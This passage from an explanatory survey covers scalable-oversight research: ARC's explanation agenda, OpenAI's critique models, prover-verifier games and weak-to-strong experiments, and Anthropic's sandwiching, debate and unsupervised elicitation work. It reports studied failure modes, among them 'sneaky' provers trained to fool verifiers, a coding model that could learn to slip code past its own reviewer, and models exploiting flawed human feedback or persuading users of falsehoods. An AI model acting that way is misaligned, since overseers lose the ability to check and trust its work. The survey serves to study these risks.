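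Matolcsi thought the full plan had about zero chance of succeeding, but that the work might still produce some useful technique.

Hilton replied that the posts described ARC's plan well, but he thought the best case for the research rested on a more limited goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He expected such a theory to have some use even if both of ARC's intended applications failed. The objections that worried him most were false alarms in anomaly detection, tiny probabilities being smaller than the error in an estimate, and facts that have no explanation. Matolcsi answered that even the limited goal would run into the problem of facts without explanations. After thinking it over and talking to others, Hilton mostly agreed, because any model that poses a realistic danger will have learned from real data.

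When Christiano responded in 2026, after returning to ARC, its plan had changed. In 2025 ARC was prepared to accept some facts about a model's own reasoning without explanation, such as the value a chess program assigns to its queen. ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, so it should be able to predict from the weights how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of winning. Only facts about the outside data may go unexplained, and ARC would prefer the simplest ones, such as "Obama follows Barack." An explanation that assumes "this model always behaves well" would score badly, because that assumption is about as complicated as the model itself.

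He also thought ARC no longer had to decide which behaviors deserve an explanation. A single explanation, about as large as the model, would cover all of its learned structure, and the estimator would handle the unstructured details by computing for longer. This answer is clearer than the one ARC had in 2025, and it gives critics a definite claim to test. It also commits ARC to explaining more than before, and Christiano acknowledged that the agenda now looks much more ambitious. ARC has not yet tried the approach on a model trained on real data.

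Another critic, Dmitry Vaintrob, liked much of ARC's work but saw little evidence that a theory of independence assumptions is the right foundation for understanding neural networks. In his view, successful theories in physics came from studying particular systems and finding assumptions that still hold when a system changes a little. A theory of neural networks could be robust to small changes in the same way without covering every possible network. Hilton called this probably the best critique he had read since ARC began the work. He still defended looking for a mathematical account of explanation, but agreed that ARC had at times focused too much on one specific version.

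### Christiano's two bets

Christiano described the program in 2026 as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. When simulated billiard balls collect on one side of a table, or a search program succeeds far more often than expected, people have almost always eventually worked out why. Christiano thought neural networks were very likely the same, only much more complicated.

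Matolcsi found even this doubtful. His most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC had looked for a simple heuristic argument and found none.

The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior it explains. Mathematicians found and explained their phenomena by hand. Ordinary training finds far more complex behavior automatically, and Christiano hopes a similar automatic search can find the explanations. He gave this less than even odds.

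There is little evidence so far. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) released tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Researchers had put substantial effort into one with 432 but did not fully understand it. The largest current models have trillions. Meanwhile, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind (Smith et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*) and Anthropic (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) have moved from full explanations toward nearer-term uses.

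ARC plans to use an automatic search instead of relying on people to understand networks by hand, so a failure at 432 parameters doesn't refute the plan. But that search does not exist yet. Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single nontrivial case of using structure to correct an estimate. He thought good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

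## What did OpenAI learn from critiques and weak supervisors?

While ARC looked for explanations, OpenAI's alignment researchers tested whether AI help lets people judge work they would otherwise misjudge. They began in 2021 with summaries of whole books, then trained models to write critiques. From 2023 they also studied what happens when a strong model learns from an unaided supervisor whose labels are often wrong.

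### Summaries of whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), whose team Christiano and Leike managed, tried the idea behind iterated amplification on real text. Someone who hasn't read a novel can't judge a summary of it, and having raters read every book would have made each judgment more than 50 times as expensive. Instead, a fixed program cut each book into short passages. A version of GPT-3 summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. Raters compared summaries of one passage or group at a time.

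For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had never seen, and rated summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6, and more than 15 percent got a 5. On average, the model's summaries still scored well below the ones people wrote. They often read like lists of events, and mistakes in the summaries of individual sections carried over into the summaries built from them.

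Some of the mistakes came from dividing the task. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Small hints of growing love or resentment might also be too minor to include in any chapter summary, even if together they form a main theme of the book. Wu and colleagues left open which tasks people can divide without losing this kind of information.

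### Critiques of summaries

A critique is a simpler kind of help, in which a model points out a flaw and a person checks whether it is real. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) describes models trained both to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. The same model did both tasks, so any information it had about a summary's flaws when summarizing should also have been available when it wrote critiques.

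They then asked raters to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Half the time, the raters also saw eight critiques from the model. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest. Some of these people planted a flaw that was hard to spot, and later checked whether the raters had found it.

| Measure | Without help | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
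| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The last row matters because raters might have accepted whatever the model suggested. Their accuracy did not drop noticeably, so most of the extra criticisms seem to have been real. But even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also fairly easy, since a person could do it in about ten minutes. Saunders and colleagues called the results a proof of concept.

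### Does a model mention every flaw it notices?

Critiques help only with flaws that the model points out. To see how much it leaves out, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generating an answer, judging whether an answer is flawed, and criticizing it. Suppose the model writes two summaries of a story. The researchers can choose between them in three ways:

1. They pick one at random. Its expected quality measures how well the model generates answers.
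2. They ask the model how likely each summary is to contain a flaw, and keep the one it scores as less likely to. This measures judging.
3. They ask the model to criticize each summary. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the summary with the less serious flaw. This measures criticizing.

If choosing summaries by the model's judgments gives better results than choosing them by its critiques, the model has information about their quality that its critiques do not convey. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, criticizing worked better than judging. Larger models were generally better at criticizing their own summaries, but the gap between judging and criticizing stayed about the same.

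This is related to ELK and can be measured. But the gap is imperfect evidence of hidden knowledge, because the model might, for example, recognize the style of a rater who tends to write poor summaries and mark a summary down without noticing any particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues also acknowledged that their approach does not address problems a model cannot put into words.

### Critics for code

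The next project used harder material from ChatGPT's own training data. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family, called CriticGPT, to review code:

1. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries.
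2. The contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code. They knew where the bug was, so they could tell which critiques had found it.
3. The researchers trained the critic on these rankings with RLHF.

Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse than critics whose training included planted bugs. This may be because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good when they had no known bug to check for.

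For comparison, other contractors reviewed the code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. Contractors preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80 percent of the time on planted bugs and 63 percent of the time on bugs ChatGPT made by itself. McAleese and colleagues thought the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because they sometimes didn't know a particular software library.

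CriticGPT was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters were that negative 6 percent of the time. The 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had already picked out, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure how much the critiques helped people see problems. But it suggests that CriticGPT was good at finding training data that needed another look. OpenAI has since described a related tool, LASER, on its *Alignment Research Blog*. LASER combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth using in safety evaluations.

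### Invented bugs

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. It did this less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people, and McAleese and colleagues described the rate as still quite high. Critiques edited by contractors were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs.

Longer critiques find more real bugs and also contain more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the model. For each piece of code, they generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

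reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticized.

In an invented example, critique A makes two comments and scores 3.0, while critique B makes five and scores 2.1. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, A wins by 3.2 to 2.6. With a bonus of 0.4, B wins by 4.1 to 3.8. Nobody knew which setting would be best for training. Finding out would have required separate training data and a separate model for each setting, which was too expensive.

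The CriticGPT experiment didn't show that critiques lead to better models. McAleese and colleagues assumed that if raters catch more bugs, the models trained on their ratings will write better code. They noted that this assumption could fail if critics give raters new biases that are consistent enough for training to exploit. The tests used short pieces of code, and the planted bugs differed from the ones models naturally make. People understood every planted bug, so the tests could not show how CriticGPT would do on a bug that no person would recognize.

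### A code reviewer in daily use

By December 2025, OpenAI was automatically reviewing every proposed change to its own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer, which they trained as part of the company's Codex coding models, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They present CriticGPT as an influence on their methods but consider it unsuitable for practical use. CriticGPT was given one short piece of code at a time, whereas the new reviewer can look through the whole codebase and run programs. In tests, GPT-5 found a greater number of serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it had this access.

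The team chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that fixing a bug early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes through distraction and lost trust. A comment that is 80 percent likely to be right saves an average of 48 − 5 − 4 = 39 minutes. One that is 10 percent likely to be right saves 6 − 5 − 18 = −17 minutes, a net loss, so the reviewer should not make it. But when an automated checker grades code during training, false alarms do little harm and the model can learn bad habits from missed bugs, so the team recommends building a separate checker for that purpose.

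OpenAI's programmers change their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues write that the reviewer has caught problems that would have blocked product launches, and that fewer changes now need a follow-up bug fix. In October 2025, it was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users, and more than 80 percent of their reactions to its comments were positive. This everyday tool fits the broader definitions of scalable oversight.

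These figures show that programmers find the comments useful, but not how many bugs the reviewer misses. The team tested the reviewer on known bugs with different amounts of computing, and it found many of them even with a small amount. But the test used bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it could not include any that everyone had missed. When the researchers reduced the computing, performance also fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

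That difference matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it could learn to write code that gets past its own review. The team has no direct way to measure this, so it compares how often the reviewer finds useful problems in code from Codex and from people. Programmers acted on 46 percent of comments on changes that Codex had written entirely, compared with 53 percent for human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues judged the reviewer similarly effective on both. If the figure for Codex fell further, it would be hard to tell whether Codex was getting more bugs past the reviewer or making fewer serious ones.

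They also name over-reliance as a serious risk, because teams may start treating a clean review as proof that code is safe.

### Training models to be easy to check

A critic is a second model that explains what is wrong with an answer. Another approach is to train the first model to give answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model without this goal, rewarding it only for getting grade-school math problems right. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

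The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives new problems and an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Training rewards the helpful version for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky version for incorrect ones that do.
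3. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so it learns to catch those tricks.

In the most successful version, the reward depended on how a solution's verifier score compared with the average for that problem. For a solution that scored 0.6 above average, the helpful prover got +0.6 if the solution was correct and −0.6 if it was wrong. For the sneaky prover, the signs were reversed. Any solution that scored below average got −1.

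Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and its solutions became easier for the contractors to check. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's solutions, and correct much more often. But the model trained only for correctness was still more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax." Letting a model reason in any form and then write a separate, readable proof might avoid it.

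Training against a small model also helped people, which was surprising because nothing in the game rewarded clarity to humans. However, contractors also found it harder to spot the errors in later sneaky solutions. This second finding came from a pilot study with design flaws, but it suggests that the game produces both good practice material for critics and a model that is better at fooling people.

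The game worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped improving from round to round and the solutions were hard to read. The game also needs correct answers for training, since without them nobody can tell a helpful solution from a sneaky one.

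### Weak-to-strong generalization

If no one can supply correct answers, developers may have to train on a supervisor's mistaken ones. OpenAI's Superalignment team studied this by letting a small model play the supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, hoped that a strong model would already understand the task and that even poor labels would be enough to show it which task to do. They wanted eventually to align a model that could take over alignment research. Their experiments had three steps:

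1. They trained a weak model on correct answers and used it to label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. They trained a strong model on those labels, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the second step gets from the first toward the third:

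PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right, the strong model trained on its labels gets 70 percent, and the ceiling is 80 percent, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the strong model only matches the weak model and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. PGR measures only the share of the gap that closes, so a rise from 60 to 61 percent with a ceiling of 62 percent also gives a PGR of 0.5.

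Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task:

| Task | PGR from training on weak labels alone | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | More than 0.2 even for very large gaps, and often more than 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss |
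| Chess puzzles: find the best move | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and up to more than 0.4 when student and supervisor were close in size | Bootstrapping |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 0.1, and almost never more than 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. But results were weakest when the task was to predict which responses people prefer. This was the task closest to real alignment training, since the reward models used in RLHF make the same kind of prediction. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances.

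### Confidence loss and bootstrapping

A student trained on weak labels may copy its supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss lets the student trust its own judgment as well. In each training example, the student aims for a mixture of two answers:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being true, the student gives it 0.8, and α is 0.75. The student's answer rounds to 1, so the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Ordinary training would pull the student down toward 0.3, but this target keeps it close to its own answer. α starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, so the student first learns what the task is.

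The confidence loss raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. GPT-4 trained this way on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the two models were close in size. It also set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which is practical only for questions with a few possible answers. If the student is confident and wrong, the method makes it more confident.

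Bootstrapping trains a strong model in several small steps instead of one large one. The weakest model labels examples for a slightly stronger one, which then labels new examples for a stronger one still. On chess puzzles, using two intermediate models improved the results, especially for the largest students. In early tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept because none of them worked on every task.

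### When the supervisor's mistakes are easy to copy

The central question in these experiments is whether a model gives its own best answer or predicts its supervisor's, as the human simulator does. ARC asked the same question about the SmartVault's reporter. Burns and colleagues looked for signs that the model was predicting its supervisor's answers.

Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have been copying some mistakes. In many cases a student improved early in training and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical limits on the strong model's error and, on that basis, recommends not training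 too long on weak labels. It also concludes that the supervisor needs to be reasonably accurate and its stated probabilities reliable.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging. But this may have been because the larger students were bad at predicting the small model's errors, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting people's. So Burns and colleagues made copying easy by adding a sentence to each question that revealed the supervisor's answer, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

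This is some of the clearest experimental support for ARC's concern. The same models on the same tasks went from recovering much of the gap to recovering almost none of it once they had an easy way to predict the labels. The test is extreme, since no real supervisor's answer would appear in every question, but other experiments gave similar results. Students did much better than their labels when the errors were completely random, because they could learn to ignore them. They improved little on their supervisor when the labels were just as accurate overall but the errors followed a pattern they could reproduce exactly.

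The language models may also have already seen good human answers in their training data. A small experiment with images partly addressed this concern. The student had learned from unlabeled images, so it had never seen a correct label. Its supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy. The student reached 64.2 percent against a ceiling of 74.9 percent, a PGR of 0.415.

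### Weak models as critics

Later work outside OpenAI combined the two lines of research. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a weak model criticize a stronger model's answers instead of labeling them. A critic that doesn't know the right answer may still help by suggesting that the strong model check a condition it missed.

Researchers first gave the critiques to strong models without further training. With one attempt per question, the share of correct answers rose from 50.5 to 52.0 percent on difficult science questions, from 61.6 to 72.1 percent on an instruction-following test, and from 71.7 to 75.0 percent on competition math. The math gain was two problems out of 60.

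Part of the improvement may have come from letting the strong model revise its work, because it got a second try only when it received a critique. Jin and colleagues also tested the worst critiques, where possible choosing ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Given 16 attempts at each instruction-following question, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8 percent of questions without critiques, 90.8 percent with ordinary critiques, and 88.0 percent with the worst ones. On the science questions, though, the worst critiques gave no benefit (83.3 percent, compared with 83.8 without critiques and 90.4 with ordinary ones).

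They then trained the strong model to answer as it would after reading a good critique, but without seeing one. On instruction-following, its average score rose from 61.6 to as much as 68.7 percent. On science questions, it rose from 38.2 to 42.7 percent partway through training, then fell to 39.3 by the end.

Jin and colleagues kept a critique for training only if the revised answer was correct. This required the researchers, though not the weak critic, to know the right answers. Their training method has not yet been tested on problems where nobody has the correct answers, the case that led OpenAI to study weak supervision.

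## What did Anthropic's oversight experiments show?

To test an oversight method, researchers need a task whose answers they know but the supervisors do not. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, later a coauthor of ARC's report on ELK, suggested a setup called sandwiching, in which the model knows more about the task than one group of people and less than another.

Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one doctor has read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed posts. People without medical training try to get it to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or looking anything up. When they think they have succeeded, doctors check the result. If it falls short, the researchers try another method. The eventual aim is a method that works the first time, because nobody could check the advice of a model that knew more than every expert.

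### People with an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first test of this idea at Anthropic. The test used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant, then another 100 without it.

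| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with its best reasoning method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, even though the model made frequent mistakes. Participants learned to trust it on single facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between to expose inconsistencies. For questions about the stories, they asked for a quotation and checked it against the text.

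The test was easier than real oversight in several ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, although their accuracy hardly improved. They talked to the model but did not train it. Bowman and colleagues also left out two of the ten participants, who had scored 84 and 89 percent unaided. Those two did not fit the design because they outperformed the model, but leaving them out makes it harder to see when a model's help is useless.

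Help also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent. Even at the highest confidence the scale allowed, the combined vote was wrong on 19 percent of MMLU questions and 12 percent of QuALITY questions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests why this is hard to avoid. In its experiments, language models persuaded unsure people of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only with people who were already confident in the truth. The assistant in the 2022 test was at least trying to help, but a deceptive model could have exploited its users' uncertainty.

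### Debates about hidden stories

In a debate, an opponent can expose such falsehoods to the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at New York University, working with Bowman, tested debate with people in every role in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from the university's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story from QuALITY and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

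The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who is assigned the wrong answer half the time. It is meant as a worst case of RLHF, where a person has to judge an expert's answer without hearing from anyone who disagrees.

Judges gave a probability for each answer and could ask for more rounds at a small cost. Their score was

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds.

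A judge who said 50 percent and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, which is worse than that baseline. The consultancy judges answered more questions correctly than they would have by guessing, but the extra rounds and some confident mistakes lowered their average by more than the additional correct answers raised it.

Debates between GPT-4 models were no more useful than consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 60 percent of the time when a person did.

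Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), a team that included Anthropic researchers, got better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. The judges, some human and some AI, again could not see the story.

| Debaters and judges | Debate | Consultancy | No expert help |
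|---|---|---|---|
| People, judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | – |
| GPT-4, judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by people (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by a model (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This fits the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for these stories and models. The researchers could measure persuasiveness without knowing the correct answers, so developers could in principle train models to be persuasive on questions nobody can answer.

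The results depended on the hidden story, though. The judge could trust the quotations from it, and Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without trusted quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. The debaters also had more information than the judge but were not necessarily better at reasoning. The team had first tried tasks with no hidden text, where debate did not improve on the judge's own answers. A dispute about a short story is unlikely to run to thousands of steps, so these experiments hardly tested the problem of obfuscated arguments.

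Michael and colleagues also warned that dishonest strategies their debaters never found might beat the judge. Only much stronger debaters could settle this, and training is one way to get them. According to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a team at Anthropic planned in 2023 to start with prompted models and then move to reinforcement learning. That effort did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later reported the first such improvement, also on QuALITY. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about subjects such as COVID-19, and found it more useful than consultancy for every type of judge tested.

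### Why drop human labels?

All these methods are meant to get better judgments from people, but by 2025 some of Anthropic's researchers were trying to do without human judgments. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons, both familiar from the team's earlier work. Models learn to exploit flaws in people's feedback, as they did in Jiaxin Wen's 2024 experiments with RLHF. They also copy people's mistakes, much as strong models copied weak models' mistakes in Collin Burns and Jan Leike's experiments with colleagues at OpenAI.

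Their alternative, unsupervised elicitation, draws out what a pretrained model can do without using any outside labels. Like the weak-to-strong experiments, it assumes the model already understands the task. If so, labels from people who understand the task less well could worsen the model's performance.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has the model label a set of claims as true or false. It looks for labels that fit together, using the score

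U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled claims) − number of contradictions.

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how easily the model can guess each label yᵢ from its claim xᵢ and the rest of the labeled set. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

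Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

The table below scores three ways of labeling them. The probabilities are invented, and α is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, although the researchers started with 50. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

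| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Sum of logs | Contradictions | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

The first set scores highest because one idea, harmlessness, explains all four labels. Without the penalty for contradictions, the last set would score highest, because "always true" is a very predictable pattern. Reversing every label in the first set would cause no contradictions either, so the method also relies on the model having already learned what "harmless" means.

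Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labeled, and gives it the label the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If this causes a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways to label the two claims and keeps the one with the highest U.
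4. If U has gone up, it keeps the change. If U has fallen by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T).

T starts at 10 and gradually falls. At first, the search has a 61 percent chance of keeping a change that lowers U by 5. When T reaches 1, the chance is less than 1 percent. Keeping such changes early on lets the search recover from a bad start. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on one task dropped only moderately.

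### Results without human labels

The researchers gave the finished labels to Llama 3 models, as training data or as examples in a prompt. They compared the results with those from each benchmark's own labels and from labels written by GPT-4o, a commercial model:

| Task | ICM labels | Benchmark's labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
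| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

On Alpaca, ICM did better than the benchmark's training labels, each of which came from one crowdworker. The blog task is the closest to superhuman oversight, since five human annotators got only 60 percent right. Labels that inaccurate would have held the model back.

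Wen, Ankner and colleagues also tried the method on Anthropic's own models. *Unsupervised Elicitation* originally described an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which an automated grader preferred to one trained with human labels. A January 2026 revision replaced this with a test on Claude Sonnet 4. A scalable version of ICM labeled 5,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained on the human labels Anthropic uses in production. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code, perhaps because human labels are more reliable where answers are clear-cut. Another Anthropic reward model graded the assistants, so the test does not show which one people would prefer.

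ICM can only find ideas that are already prominent in the model. To show this, the researchers invented a reader who likes a poem only if it mentions the sun. The model had no way to know about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance. The original version of ICM also had trouble with long inputs, because it has to fit many labeled examples into one prompt. People still have to write down the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model understands them as intended.

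### Do simpler methods work as well?

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, a group that included one of ICM's authors, tested which parts of the method mattered. For each part, they measured how much it closed the performance gap between a model given no examples and the same model given many correctly labeled ones. A prompt with a few randomly labeled examples closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap, depending on the task. Much of the benefit seems to come from showing the model what kind of question it has to answer.

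A simple loop did better still. The model labels a batch of claims, a program removes the contradictions, and the results become examples for the next batch. This loop closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap with prompts, and a similar procedure closed 91 to 99 percent with training. Methods that never directly optimize mutual predictability can also come close to matching correct labels on these benchmarks, so matching them is weaker evidence for ICM than it first appears.

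The result also depended on small training sets. When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved by around 10 percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods improved less, in most cases not at all, and some fell to near chance. With that much data, correct labels probably teach the model something new, which no method of drawing out existing knowledge can do. The researchers did not test ICM at that size.

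They had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings that the original team confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent. Someone without correct labels would not know when to stop. ICM was also slow, because checking one new label means running the model again on every claim labeled so far. Labeling 256 examples took hours on four high-end chips, while the simple loop labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

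On TruthfulQA, the rule for finding contradictions used the correct labels. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that isn't home to a national government. The rule required four suggested answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, to share a label because all four had the same correct label. A model that recognized one of them as wrong therefore labeled the other three correctly too. The original team had taken care to keep labels out of the data, and one member had replicated the findings with separate code on a Claude model. But this rule revealed some information about the correct labels, so the 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA is not a fully unsupervised result.

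The blog, math and Alpaca results do not have this problem. In all four tasks, though, the true answer was also the most prominent pattern for the model to find. Shrivastava and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect the same results where a false human belief is just as consistent and prominent. Later stress tests examined such cases.

### Nine Claude agents study weak supervision

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an attempt by Wen, Qiu and colleagues to have AI do this kind of research. They gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the weak-to-strong problem, with a model of half a billion parameters supervising one of four billion. The agents had to raise the PGR, the share of the performance gap between the two models that weak supervision closes. They could run experiments, read each other's findings and submit predictions for scoring as often as they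 liked.

Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Starting each agent in a different direction helped, even when the direction was as vague as "use interpretability tools". Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR a little under three times the researchers' best.

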